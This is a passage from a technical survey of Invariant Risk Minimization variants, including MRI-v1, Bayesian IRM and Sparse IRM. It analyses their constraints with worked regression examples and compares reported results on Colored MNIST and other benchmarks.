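| Ensemble game | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 12.8 ± 2.6 |
| IRMv1 | 85.3 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 0.2 |

ADMM scores 16 points lower in the test than the penalty it was meant to improve on, although Alesiani and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that ADMM is effective. Neither method solves the task, since guessing gives 50 percent. The penalty version is close to guessing even on its training data, and ADMM still relies on colour. With ten environments in sequence, the test scores fall to 21.8 percent for ADMM and 31.0 percent for the penalty. These scores may be too high, because the researchers chose settings partly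 by performance on the test environment.

With both environments available at once and 50,000 images, the Bayesian penalty reaches 66.6 percent and plain IRMv1 reaches 67.5 percent. The paper gives no ADMM result for this setting, the only one in which ADMM would impose all the conditions together. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about hard constraints as a way to solve the IRM problem. *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* has since proposed a wider class of methods for the sequential setting.

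### Isolated solutions

Even a solver that satisfies the equations exactly can end at the wrong predictor. Huh and Baidya show this with a small regression whose label is a random direction, represented by a point on a circle. The invariant feature equals the label with probability 0.75 and is otherwise a random direction. The spurious feature works the same way, but its probability $p$ is 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0 in the test. For a linear predictor with weights $(w_i, w_s)$ on the two features, the scalar-head condition is

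$$w_i^2+w_s^2+1.5\,p\,w_iw_s-0.75\,w_i-p\,w_s=0 .$$

This equation describes an ellipse for each training environment. The two ellipses intersect at four points. The risks below come from Huh and Baidya's formulas.

| Weights $(w_i, w_s)$ | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.24) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| (0.75, 0), invariant | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| (0.67, −0.24) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

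Each point has no feasible neighbours, so it is a local optimum of the constrained problem. A local solver that reaches one of them cannot move to a better one without violating the constraints, so its starting point determines which point it returns. Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent with a penalty weight of 50,000 from several starting points, and most runs did not find the invariant solution.

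The usual remedy of running the solver many times and keeping the result with the lowest objective fails here because it selects (0.67, 0.24), which uses the spurious feature. A perfect global solver would return the same predictor, so the restricted head causes the failure, not the search. Adding environments doesn't help either, because when $w_i=2/3$ the terms containing $p$ cancel, and both non-invariant solutions satisfy the condition for every value of $p$.

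Huh and Baidya also tried requiring the two gradients to equal each other instead of zero. This leaves two local optima, and the non-invariant one, (0.67, 0.45), again has the lower training risk.

### A linear constraint instead

The difficulty comes from the term for the squared output, which makes the condition quadratic in the weights and depends on the environment. Huh and Baidya remove it by reversing the roles of features and labels. IRM keeps the average label for a given output constant across environments, while their method, MRI, keeps the average output for a given label constant. Its practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average product of output $o$ and label $y$ be the same:

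$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[o\,y]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[o\,y]\quad\text{for all training environments } e,e'.$$

For a linear predictor, this is a linear equation in the weights. In the example it becomes $0.75w_i+w_s=0.75w_i+0.8w_s$, which forces $w_s=0$ and leaves a convex problem whose only optimum is (0.75, 0).

Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and if the average products of the spurious features with the label vary across environments in enough independent directions. In the proof, the invariant features contribute the same amount in every environment and cancel out, leaving one equation on the spurious weights for each independent difference between environments.

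The cancellation requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The running regression violates this because the variances of both $X_1$ and $Y$ depend on $s$. The average product in this regression is $s(a+2b)$, so the constraint becomes $a=-2b$. This excludes the correct predictor (1, 0), and the best remaining choice is to predict zero. Every linear predictor satisfies the full MRI condition, however, because the average of $X_1$ given $Y$ is $Y/2$ and the average of $X_2$ given $Y$ is $Y$ for every $s$. The method with the full condition therefore reduces to ERM.

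Where the assumption holds, the linear constraint performs better in the experiments. The next table gives test results over ten initializations on two image tasks. In the first, the model must infer a direction from the coarse wave pattern in an image, which is the invariant feature, and a fine pattern is the spurious feature. The second is the original Colored MNIST. The oracle is ERM trained on data in which the spurious feature is uninformative.

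| Method | Risk, wave images | Risk, Colored MNIST | Accuracy, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.46 | 0.58 | 74% |
| ERM | 1.37 | 1.44 | 10% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 23% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66% |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.54 | 0.66 | 63% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 65% |

The multipliers raise IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 43 points. This gain overstates their advantage over the penalty method, because the penalty weight of 10,000 often drove the network to the zero predictor, and other studies got over 60 percent with a better-tuned penalty. MRI-v1 depends much less on the choice of solver, as expected given its constraint's simpler shape.

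The gains disappear on photographs. On VLCS (photographs from several sources), ERM reaches 75 percent test accuracy, IRMv1 with multipliers 74 and MRI-v1 71. On Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different locations), the accuracies are 39, 38 and 36 percent. Huh and Baidya suggest that both methods need the environments to contain similar inputs, which may not be true of these collections.

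### Adjusting the weights during training

Multi-objective optimization treats the training risk and the invariance penalty as separate goals. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution is at least as good on every goal and better on one. The trade-offs these solutions achieve form the Pareto front. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this view to explain why tuning a fixed weight can fail. Minimizing a weighted sum can reach only the convex parts of the front, so some trade-offs can't be reached with any weight. Their optimizer instead adjusts the weights during training to find a descent direction when the goals conflict.

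However, the invariant predictor may not be on the Pareto front. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit problem, a predictor that uses colour can beat the invariant one under a scalar head. Chen and colleagues point out that no weighting of the two goals can then recover the invariant predictor. Hard constraints fail for the same reason.

To fix this, they add a third goal, minimizing the variance of the risks across environments (the REx penalty). They prove that with it, the invariant predictors in the two-bit problem are exactly those of the original IRM. The proof covers environments with the same label noise, where an invariant predictor has the same risk everywhere. In the running regression, the only predictor with equal risks is (0, 1), which relies entirely on the effect of $Y$, so the extra goal would pull training towards the spurious feature.

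Chen and colleagues report that their optimizer improves IRMv1 on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. A related rule for choosing among trained models raises performance by up to 10 percent on three other datasets. But a Pareto-optimal solution need not have zero gradients. The Pareto front normally includes the ERM solution, so the method still has to favor some trade-offs over others.

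*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) changes how the penalty combines the gradients. Lai and Wang interpret the IRM penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much the risk varies as the classifier changes. In image denoising, a total variation based on absolute values preserves sharp edges better than one based on squares. They therefore replace the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient. For two gradients of 1 and 3, the penalty falls from 5 to 4. Both penalties are zero only when every gradient is zero, so they impose the same exact constraint and differ only at a finite penalty weight. In the regression, the new penalty still grows with the fourth power of the weight on $X_2$, so IRMv1's slow convergence remains. Lai and Wang describe their results on several benchmarks as competitive.

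*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) turns the penalty weight into a Lagrange multiplier. Its primal-dual algorithm updates the model to lower the objective and the multiplier to raise it, aiming for what the paper calls a semi-Nash equilibrium. The paper reports better results than Lai and Wang's method in most situations. Users no longer have to tune the weight, but learning it doesn't guarantee an exact solution. A multiplier on a squared penalty may have to grow without limit because the penalty's slope vanishes where the constraint holds, as it does with the constraint $b^2=0$.

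## Treating the classifier as uncertain when data are limited

The methods so far seek a classifier that is optimal in every environment on the training sample, but IRM requires it to be optimal in every environment's population. As the first section explained, a network that memorizes the sample satisfies the constraint with any features, while noise can leave a small model with no useful solution. Bayesian methods replace each fitted classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, which is wide when data are scarce.

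### When memorization satisfies the constraint

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that a model with zero training loss solves the whole IRM problem on the sample, including its constraint. Such a model also minimizes the objectives of IRMv1 and REx.

Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but a model with a training loss of 0.001 in every environment misses the constraint by at most 0.001, because no head can have a negative risk.

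The gradient can vanish either because the model relies on the invariant feature or because it has memorized the labels. Let $m$ be the score that a model gives to an example's recorded label, negative if the model favours the other label. With the head fixed at 1, the example contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the gradient. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only the digit disagrees with a quarter of the labels, and the contributions from those examples cancel the rest when its scores have magnitude 1.1. A network that has memorized the labels agrees with all of them, so nothing cancels, but each contribution shrinks as the scores grow, from a magnitude of 0.24 at $m=2$ to 0.0005 at $m=10$.

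Lin and colleagues observed this in ordinary ERM training on Colored MNIST, where they measured the invariance penalty without applying it. They also switched the colour of each test image and counted how often the prediction changed. By the end of training, the REx penalty was close to zero, yet 60 to 70 percent of predictions still changed with the colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less data. Bae and colleagues report that training with the IRMv1 penalty on small samples also brought the penalty close to zero without making the predictor invariant, even with more environments than spurious features.

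### Interpolation can preclude invariance

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some settings, no rule for choosing among the memorizing models that satisfy the constraint will work. They study linear classifiers that *interpolate*, meaning they classify every training example correctly, here with some margin.

The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The core direction $\mu_c$ predicts the label equally well in every environment, while $\theta$ sets the strength and sign of the spurious direction $\mu_s$'s correlation with the label. One training environment has $\theta_1=1$ and the other has some $\theta_2$. The *robust error* is the worst error over all $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

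For $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, each more than 65, and $N$ in total, the theorem covers normalized margins $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$ and $\theta_2>-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. Wald and colleagues show that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension $d>N$ for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99 percent:

- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error below any target chosen in advance.
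- A simple average of the labelled examples interpolates the data.
- Any learned classifier that interpolates with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least one half.

Invariant interpolating classifiers exist in this setting, since the core direction separates the data if the target error is small enough. But the directions are random and the dimension is high, so no algorithm can use the sample to tell the classifier along the core direction from other interpolating classifiers.

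The proof shows that only the part of a classifier built from the training examples matters, because any other part is almost perpendicular to both $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$. This part is a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. In high dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so fitting an example requires giving it enough positive weight. Each example from environment 1 then adds some of $\mu_s$ to the classifier. If $\theta_2$ is zero or positive, the examples from environment 2 can't cancel this contribution.

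The theorem has a lower limit on $\theta_2$ because a clearly negative $\theta_2$ would make cancellation possible. The limit is about −0.01 when the environments are the same size and the margin is the largest the theorem covers. It disappears when environment 2 is small enough relative to environment 1. The theorem shows that bad settings exist, but it doesn't imply that every interpolating network fails on every dataset.

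In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, IRMv1 and four other methods beat ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all five began to interpolate and lost most of their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

The two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by imposing invariance on a much smaller model. It fits a separate classifier for each environment on half of that environment's data, then uses the other half to choose two coefficients for combining these classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. For example, if $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, coefficients of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious direction and keep half of the core direction.

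The theory requires positive examples to have the same average score in both environments, which is closer to Huh and Baidya's condition than to IRM's. Wald and colleagues also tried the approach on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. With about 1,000 or more features, an ordinary penalty no longer reduced the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds. The penalty in the two-stage method reduced it by 20 percent on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the same data in this experiment, so the benefit seems to come from the small second stage and not only from held-out data.

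### Sampling noise and the need for slack

Small models face the opposite problem. Suppose the running regression has a third environment with $s=1$, in addition to those with 0.04 and 4. In the population, all three constraints hold at (1, 0). Now let the three samples match the population exactly, except that the slopes of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone are $1+d_1$, $1+d_2$ and $1+d_3$, in order of increasing $s$. Subtracting the constraints from one another gives

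$$24.75\,b^2=a(d_1-d_3),\qquad 0.75\,b^2=a(d_2-d_3).$$

A nonzero predictor can satisfy both only if $d_1-d_3$ is exactly 33 times $d_2-d_3$. Random errors meet this condition with probability zero, so an exact solver returns the zero predictor. More data make the errors smaller, but the probability of meeting the condition remains zero.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore allow some slack. They minimize the training risk over predictors whose penalty, the average squared gradient with respect to a scalar head, is at most $\varepsilon$. Their general theorem requires more data when some candidate's penalty is close to $\varepsilon$, because noise could then put the estimated penalty on the wrong side of the threshold. With $\varepsilon=0$, the invariant predictor's penalty is exactly at the threshold, and the theorem gives no guarantee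 for any sample size.

For linear models with confounders or effects of the label, they prove a more specific result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every solution of the sample problem with slack $\varepsilon/2$ is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the desired coefficients if the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

Here $L'$ bounds the gradient for a single example and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate predictors. With $L'=1$, a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, a distance of 0.1 requires 2.8 million examples. Halving the distance requires 16 times as many examples. ERM stays biased in these models even with unlimited data. When the best predictor from all the inputs is the same in every environment, the two approaches need similar amounts of data and reach the same solution.

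The specific theorem depends on strong assumptions. The candidates must exclude predictors close to zero, which removes the trivial solution in advance. The number of environments must grow with the number of features, and the environments must differ enough for the constraints to rule out every candidate farther than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the target. For a fixed set of environments, this last condition fails once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because at the target the residuals are uncorrelated with the causes in every environment. In the running regression with two environments, a slack of 0.01 allows a weight of up to 0.27 on $X_2$, rather than $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, and reducing that weight tenfold requires a slack 10,000 times smaller. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the proof, which Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected.

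Their experiments on the original Colored MNIST show how much data the IRMv1 penalty needs. Models trained with it reached a test accuracy of 23 percent with 1,000 training images, 40 percent with 10,000 and 67 percent with 60,000. ERM's accuracy stayed between 22 and 30 percent.

### Comparing posteriors instead of fitted heads

A fixed slack treats a disagreement of a given size the same whether it comes from ten examples or ten thousand. Bayesian IRM (BIRM), the method of Lin and colleagues, takes the amount of data into account. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over heads before any data are seen, and uses Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*, the distribution given the data. For a given representation, each environment has a posterior $q^e$ based on its own data, and there is another posterior, $q$, based on the pooled data.

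Let $L^e(w,\Phi)$ be the negative log-likelihood of environment $e$'s data, which plays the role of its risk. The objective is

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Bigl[\mathbb E_{w\sim q}L^e(w,\Phi)+\lambda\bigl(\mathbb E_{w\sim q}L^e(w,\Phi)-\mathbb E_{w\sim q^e}L^e(w,\Phi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The penalty measures how much better an environment's own posterior fits its data than the pooled posterior does. It is the value-function gap from the section on bilevel methods, averaged over uncertain heads.

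Suppose the representation in the running regression outputs only $X_1$, and we have 100 examples from each of two environments, with known noise variances. The standard error of each slope is 0.1. The true slope is 1 in both environments, but suppose the estimates are 1.08 and 0.94, so the exact constraint fails on this sample. With a nearly flat prior, the posteriors for the slopes are Gaussians centred on the two estimates with standard deviations of 0.1, and about half of their area overlaps.

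The pooled posterior is centred on 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Moving an environment from its own estimate to 1.01 lowers its log-likelihood by 0.245. A head drawn from the pooled posterior lowers it by 0.495 on average, including the 0.245 from the shift. A head drawn from the environment's own, wider posterior lowers it by 0.5 on average. The penalty is the first average minus the second, or −0.005 per environment, which is practically zero. If the representation outputs only $X_2$, with estimates at the population values of 0.07 and 0.89, the two penalties add up to about 198.

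This tolerance also covers small violations that are real. The optimal coefficients of the feature $X_1+0.01X_2$ from the first section differ by only 0.0024 between the environments. That difference would equal one standard error with about 350,000 examples per environment, so with a few thousand examples the penalty would accept the feature.

The published formula for the pooled posterior loses part of this benefit. It counts the prior term once for every environment, which makes the pooled posterior as wide as that of a single environment. In the example, the penalty returns to 0.245, the same value the point estimates give. When the loss is quadratic, two posteriors of equal width contribute equal amounts of uncertainty, which cancel in the subtraction.

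### The approximation and the training steps

Exact posteriors are impractical for most networks, so Lin and colleagues use *variational inference*, which searches a simple family of distributions for the best approximation. Their family consists of Gaussians with independent coordinates. For environment $e$, with data $D^e$ and prior $p_0$, they solve

$$q^e=\arg\max_{q'}\ \mathbb E_{w\sim q'}\ln p(D^e\mid w,\Phi)-\mathrm{KL}(q'\,\|\,p_0).$$

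The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the approximation departs from the prior. Solving this problem for every environment at every step would be slow, so the algorithm takes a shortcut:

1. Draw a batch of data from each environment and compute its features.
2. Update the pooled posterior.
3. For each environment, copy the pooled posterior and move its mean by one gradient step on that environment's loss. The spread stays the same.
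4. Draw heads from the pooled and separate posteriors with the same random numbers, and estimate the objective.
5. Update the representation.

Sharing the random numbers in step 4 makes most of the noise cancel in the subtraction. On Colored MNIST with 20,000 images, Lin and colleagues report a test accuracy of 67.0 percent for the full algorithm and 63.9 percent with separate random numbers. Using point estimates instead of distributions gives 57.3 percent. The one-step shortcut lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points.

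The paper's supplement describes an even simpler version. It fixes the mean of a scalar head at 1, as IRMv1 does, and leaves the variance for the user to tune.

### What the random heads change

BIRM solves a smoothed version of the original problem. With the one-step shortcut and a small step, its penalty is roughly proportional to the squared length of

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\,\nabla_wL^e(w,\Phi),$$

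the environment's gradient averaged over random heads. IRMv0 and IRMv1 use the gradient at a single head.

Averaging over random heads greatly increases the penalty on a network that has memorized its labels. Suppose the scalar head has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and every example has a score of 10 in favour of its label. With the head fixed at 1, the slope has size 0.0005, so the IRMv1 penalty is only about 0.002 even with the weight of 10,000 that Lin and colleagues use. But about 2 percent of the random heads are negative and reverse the predictions, which produces a large loss. The average slope is 0.3, so the weighted squared slope is about 900. Higher scores increase this penalty further, so a network can no longer keep it small by memorizing the data with high confidence.

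This mechanism requires a non-quadratic loss. With squared error, the average gradient over random heads equals the gradient at their mean, so the shortcut leaves the penalty unchanged. Randomness then affects only the first term of the objective, where it discourages large outputs.

If the posteriors narrow as data accumulate, the smoothing disappears and the method approaches the original constraint, or its scalar version if the head is scalar. In the simpler implementation, the variance doesn't shrink unless the user reduces it. That version also keeps the extra solutions that Kamath and colleagues found for scalar heads.

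The prior contributes less than the word "Bayesian" might suggest. A Gaussian prior centred on zero pulls all the heads towards zero, which makes them more similar when data are scarce, but it pulls harder where there is less information. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the estimated slope equals the true slope of 1, the posterior mean is 0.99 with 100 examples and 0.91 with ten, so two environments of these sizes would seem to disagree about the correct feature. The version with a fixed mean and a hand-tuned variance does not use the prior, so its benefit comes only from the random heads.

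### Experiments on data size and model size

The main experiment reduces the amount of Colored MNIST training data. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, that Lin and colleagues report for networks with 390 hidden units. The last row shows ERM trained without the spurious feature.

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
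| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| BIRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| ERM, no spurious feature | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

With the full dataset, BIRM is less than one point ahead of REx. With 10,000 images, it is 23 points ahead and within one point of the network trained without the spurious feature. One would expect this pattern from a method that mainly reduces sampling error.

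Larger networks widen the difference. With 10,000 images, increasing the hidden units from 64 to 1,024 lowers REx's accuracy from 55.2 to 32.4 percent, but BIRM's only from 67.4 to 63.5 percent. The colour-switching test also supports the explanation. At the end of training, the older methods' penalties are close to zero, although 20 to 40 percent of their predictions still change with the colour. With BIRM, the penalty and the share of predictions that change with the colour fall together.

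Ordinary regularization achieves part of this. With 10,000 images, stronger weight decay and early stopping together raise IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6 to 50.7 percent. BIRM reaches 66.7 percent in training and 66.4 percent in testing, so it neither memorizes the labels nor depends much on colour. BIRM takes 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 on this task, and 1.1 times as long with a larger image network.

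The researchers also fitted linear regressions similar to the running example. With 5,000 examples, the test errors of IRMv1 and BIRM were 2.15 and 1.82. With 500 examples they were 13.75 and 3.86, compared with 1.02 for a model without the spurious features. This gain is large given that, with squared error, posteriors of equal width leave the penalty unchanged. It may come from discouraging large outputs or from posteriors of unequal width. The reported ablation can't be used to tell which, because it covers only Colored MNIST.

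All these results are averages over three runs, and most of the training settings on Colored MNIST come from earlier IRM studies. Experiments by Ahuja and colleagues independently confirm that IRMv1 deteriorates with little data, but they do not test the Bayesian remedy. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* independently compares BIRM with other methods. It measures how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy, and treats a similar mismatch in every environment as a sign of invariance. On Colored MNIST, BIRM and IRMv1 are among the four more consistent methods. The most consistent is a variant of IRMv1 that also penalizes the variance of the features. These results modestly support BIRM but do not replicate its advantage on small samples.

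### Environments that arrive in sequence

Bayes' rule offers a natural way to learn from environments one at a time, since the posterior after one dataset can serve as the prior for the next. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* extends this idea to IRM, with distributions over both the representation and the head. When environment $e$ arrives, the distribution over heads $q_w$ must be a stationary point of

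$$\mathbb E\,R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_w\,\|\,q_w^-),$$

where $q_w^-$ is the distribution left by the previous environment and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. The previous section described the updates that enforce this condition.

Passing on the posterior does not by itself favour invariance. If the calculation is exact, the final posterior depends only on the combined data, as if all the environments had arrived at once without environment labels. With enough data, it settles on the same predictor as pooled training. In the previous section's table, variational continual learning, which relies only on this mechanism, did far worse than guessing on the test.

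The stationarity condition doesn't fully correct for this, because it includes the pull towards the previous head. In the running regression, the best coefficients for the feature $X_1+X_2$ are 0.10 and 0.57 in the two environments. If the pull and the new data have equal weight, the mean head settles at about 0.34, which meets the condition exactly but is optimal in neither environment.

The paper also offers an information-theoretic argument. Each update chooses the distribution closest to the previous one within a set allowed by the new environment, so the final distribution can give positive probability only to models that every environment allows. But the Gaussian distributions common in variational methods give positive density to every parameter value, so intersecting their supports excludes no models. The argument therefore doesn't explain how a method that uses them would discard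 a spurious feature.

### Later approaches

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) models uncertainty about which features are invariant, rather than about the classifier, by inferring a posterior distribution over the set of invariant features. The model builds on the same framework as invariant causal prediction, the method that competed with the bounded game in regression. It selects from features that the user supplies, whereas IRM also has to learn the features.

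*Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian methods to large pre-trained models with only a few labelled examples. Yoshida and Slavakis address the same overfitting without a posterior, by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training distributions. This has a similar effect to training on more varied environments, and they report improvements with overparameterized networks.

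## Limiting how many features the model may use

A network can fit a sample without the causal feature only if it has enough other features, or enough weights, to replace it. Sparse methods let the representation use only a fixed number of features or weights. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) propose one such method, Sparse IRM, in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*. They argue that spurious and random features far outnumber invariant ones, so a small enough network cannot hold them all and must use the invariant ones to lower its loss.

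### The budget and the random mask

Sparse IRM attaches a mask $m$ to the representation's parameters $\Phi$. Each entry of the mask is 1 if the model may use that parameter and 0 if not. With $v$ for the head, the problem is

$$\min_{v,\Phi,m}\ \sum_e R^e(v,m\odot\Phi)+\lambda J(v,m\odot\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m\in\{0,1\}^{d},\ \ \sum_i m_i\le K.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and $K$ is the budget. The invariance penalty $J$ is either the IRMv1 penalty or the REx penalty. As written, the IRMv1 penalty takes the gradient with respect to the whole head, so it is closer to IRMv0. The experiments use a penalty weight of 10,000. Because this weight is finite, Sparse IRM keeps the relaxation error and addresses only sampling error.

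A network has too many possible masks to try them all, and a mask of zeros and ones has no derivative. Zhou and colleagues therefore make each entry random, equal to 1 with probability $s_i$, and train the probabilities. They adapt the procedure from *Effective Sparsification of Neural Networks with Global Sparsity Constraint* (2021). Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a soft mask with entries $m_i=\sigma\bigl((\ln\tfrac{s_i}{1-s_i}+g_{1,i}-g_{0,i})/\tau\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the $g$'s are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution.
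2. Compute the objective for the masked network on a batch of data.
3. Take a gradient step on the weights and the probabilities.
4. Move the probabilities back inside the budget.

The formula in step 1 is the Gumbel-softmax trick. The random numbers do not depend on $s_i$, so the mask is a smooth function of the probabilities and gradients can pass through it. Each mask entry is above one half with probability exactly $s_i$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ pushes the entries towards 0 or 1.

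Step 4 finds the nearest probabilities that add up to at most $K$. It subtracts the same amount from each one and cuts off the results at 0 and 1. For example, with four weights and $K = 2$, a gradient step might produce 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 2. Once the probabilities add up to $K$, raising one lowers the others. After training, a single draw of the mask gives the final sparse network.

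### Which features a budget selects

A tight limit on the number of features does not by itself favour causes. Suppose the regression in the running example has the cause $X_1$ and five effects, each equal to $Y$ plus its own independent noise of variance 1. The training environments again have $s=0.04$ and $s=4$. The penalty is the shared head's excess risk over each environment's best head, as in the section on bilevel methods, summed over the environments. Zhou and colleagues use this form in their proofs. With unlimited data, the values are as follows.

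| Features used | Summed training risk | Excess risk | Objective at $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 4.04 | 0 | 4.04 |
| One effect | 1.60 | 0.64 | 14.41 |
| Two effects | 0.89 | 0.35 | 7.90 |
| Three effects | 0.62 | 0.23 | 5.24 |
| Four effects | 0.47 | 0.17 | 3.83 |
| Five effects | 0.38 | 0.13 | 2.96 |

Without the penalty, the model selects only effects at every budget from one to five features, because they have the lower training risk. With the penalty, it selects the cause alone at a budget of one, two or three. Mixtures of the cause and effects are never the best choice at this penalty weight. A budget of four is too large, because four effects together have a lower penalized risk than the cause. If the effects then reverse their sign at $s=4$, the predictor that uses them has a risk of 30.4, compared with 4.0 for the cause.

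The loose budget fails here even without overfitting. Averaging several effects cancels much of their noise, so their average is close to $Y$. A model that uses this average has small risk in every environment, so its excess risk, which can't be larger than its risk, is also small. Raising $\lambda$ to 200 helps, but a model using twenty effects would still score better than one using the cause.

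*ZIN* (2022), which studies how to learn invariant features without given environments, proves the two requirements separately. Any mask that includes a spurious feature incurs a penalty, which outweighs any difference in loss if $\lambda$ is large enough, and any mask that leaves out an invariant feature has a higher loss. In the regression, the $\lambda$ needed depends on how many effects the budget allows.

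A budget can also be too small for the model to use the cause. Suppose the model receives two measurements, $X_1+Z$ and $Z$, instead of $X_1$ itself, where $Z$ is unrelated background variation with variance 100. The model needs both to recover the cause. With a budget of one feature and $\lambda=20$, predicting zero is best, with an objective of 8.08. If $\lambda$ is below about 10, using a single effect is better than predicting zero. The model doesn't use the cause in either case. Images can have the same problem, because recognizing a digit takes many pixels, while a few are enough to identify its colour.

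Even when the cause needs only one feature, the environments may be too similar for the penalty to select it. With the variances of 10 and 20 from the original IRM paper, a single effect has an excess risk of only 0.0075, and $\lambda$ must exceed about 3,750 before a budget of one feature selects the cause. Yoshida and Slavakis describe the same problem for IRMv1. If the training environments are very similar, a spurious representation with a low loss can satisfy a slightly relaxed gradient constraint in training but violate it in the test. Limiting the number of features does not prevent this, because a model can use a single strong effect and stay within the budget.

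Sparsity is more useful against features that satisfy the invariance constraint by accident. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) considers four candidate features and a budget of one feature. One candidate is invariant, one is an ordinary spurious feature, and two satisfy the constraint by accident, so the constraint does not prevent the failures they cause. With the constraint alone, the model uses the two accidental features along with the invariant one. With the budget alone, it may choose the ordinary spurious feature. With both, it chooses the invariant one. The argument depends on the invariant feature predicting the training labels better than either accidental feature does. If an accidental feature predicted them better, the model would choose it instead.

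### The theorem and its correction

Zhou and colleagues prove their main result for a linear model with a mask on its input features. The label is a linear function of $d_{\mathrm{inv}}$ causes plus noise. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise whose size differs between the two environments, and the remaining features are pure noise. Unlike in the running regression, the causes and the label have the same distribution in both environments. The theorem also assumes that:

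- the features, after rescaling, are bounded;
- the label noise has no heavy tails;
- every cause has at least a minimum variance and a minimum coefficient;
- the noise in every spurious feature varies between environments by at least a fixed amount;
- the association between the label and the spurious features does not vanish in certain directions.

With $n$ examples per environment, $d$ features in total and a budget of $K=d_{\mathrm{inv}}$, the claim is that if

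$$n>Q_1+Q_2\ln(d/\delta),$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mask that selects exactly the causes has a lower objective on the sample than any other mask within the budget. The constants $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ do not depend on $d$. Ten times as many irrelevant features would therefore raise the requirement by only $2.3\,Q_2$ examples.

The user would have to know the number of causes to set this budget. The required $\lambda$ also depends on unknown quantities, such as the variance of the label noise. The theorem identifies the best mask but does not show that training with random masks finds it.

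The published proof also has errors. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) report that it mixes sample and population quantities and omits an error term. It also assumes that the environments' feature covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, which is generally false when a spurious feature is correlated with a cause. They give a new proof for a more general model in which spurious features can differ in strength. The number of examples required is polynomial in the number of causes and still only logarithmic in $d$. Their theorem supports the original idea, but it too requires comparing all the subsets within the budget, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features from 1,000.

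### Results by model size

Zhou and colleagues vary the width of a small network on Colored MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in percent with 20,000 training images and the IRMv1 penalty. MRM is an earlier method that prunes the network after training, and the last row shows ERM trained without the spurious feature.

| Method | 64 hidden units | 160 | 390 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.5 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
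| IRMv1, full network | 55.6 | 62.4 | 47.3 | 36.8 |
| MRM | 60.7 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| Sparse IRM | 64.7 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| ERM, no spurious feature | 66.9 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.6 |

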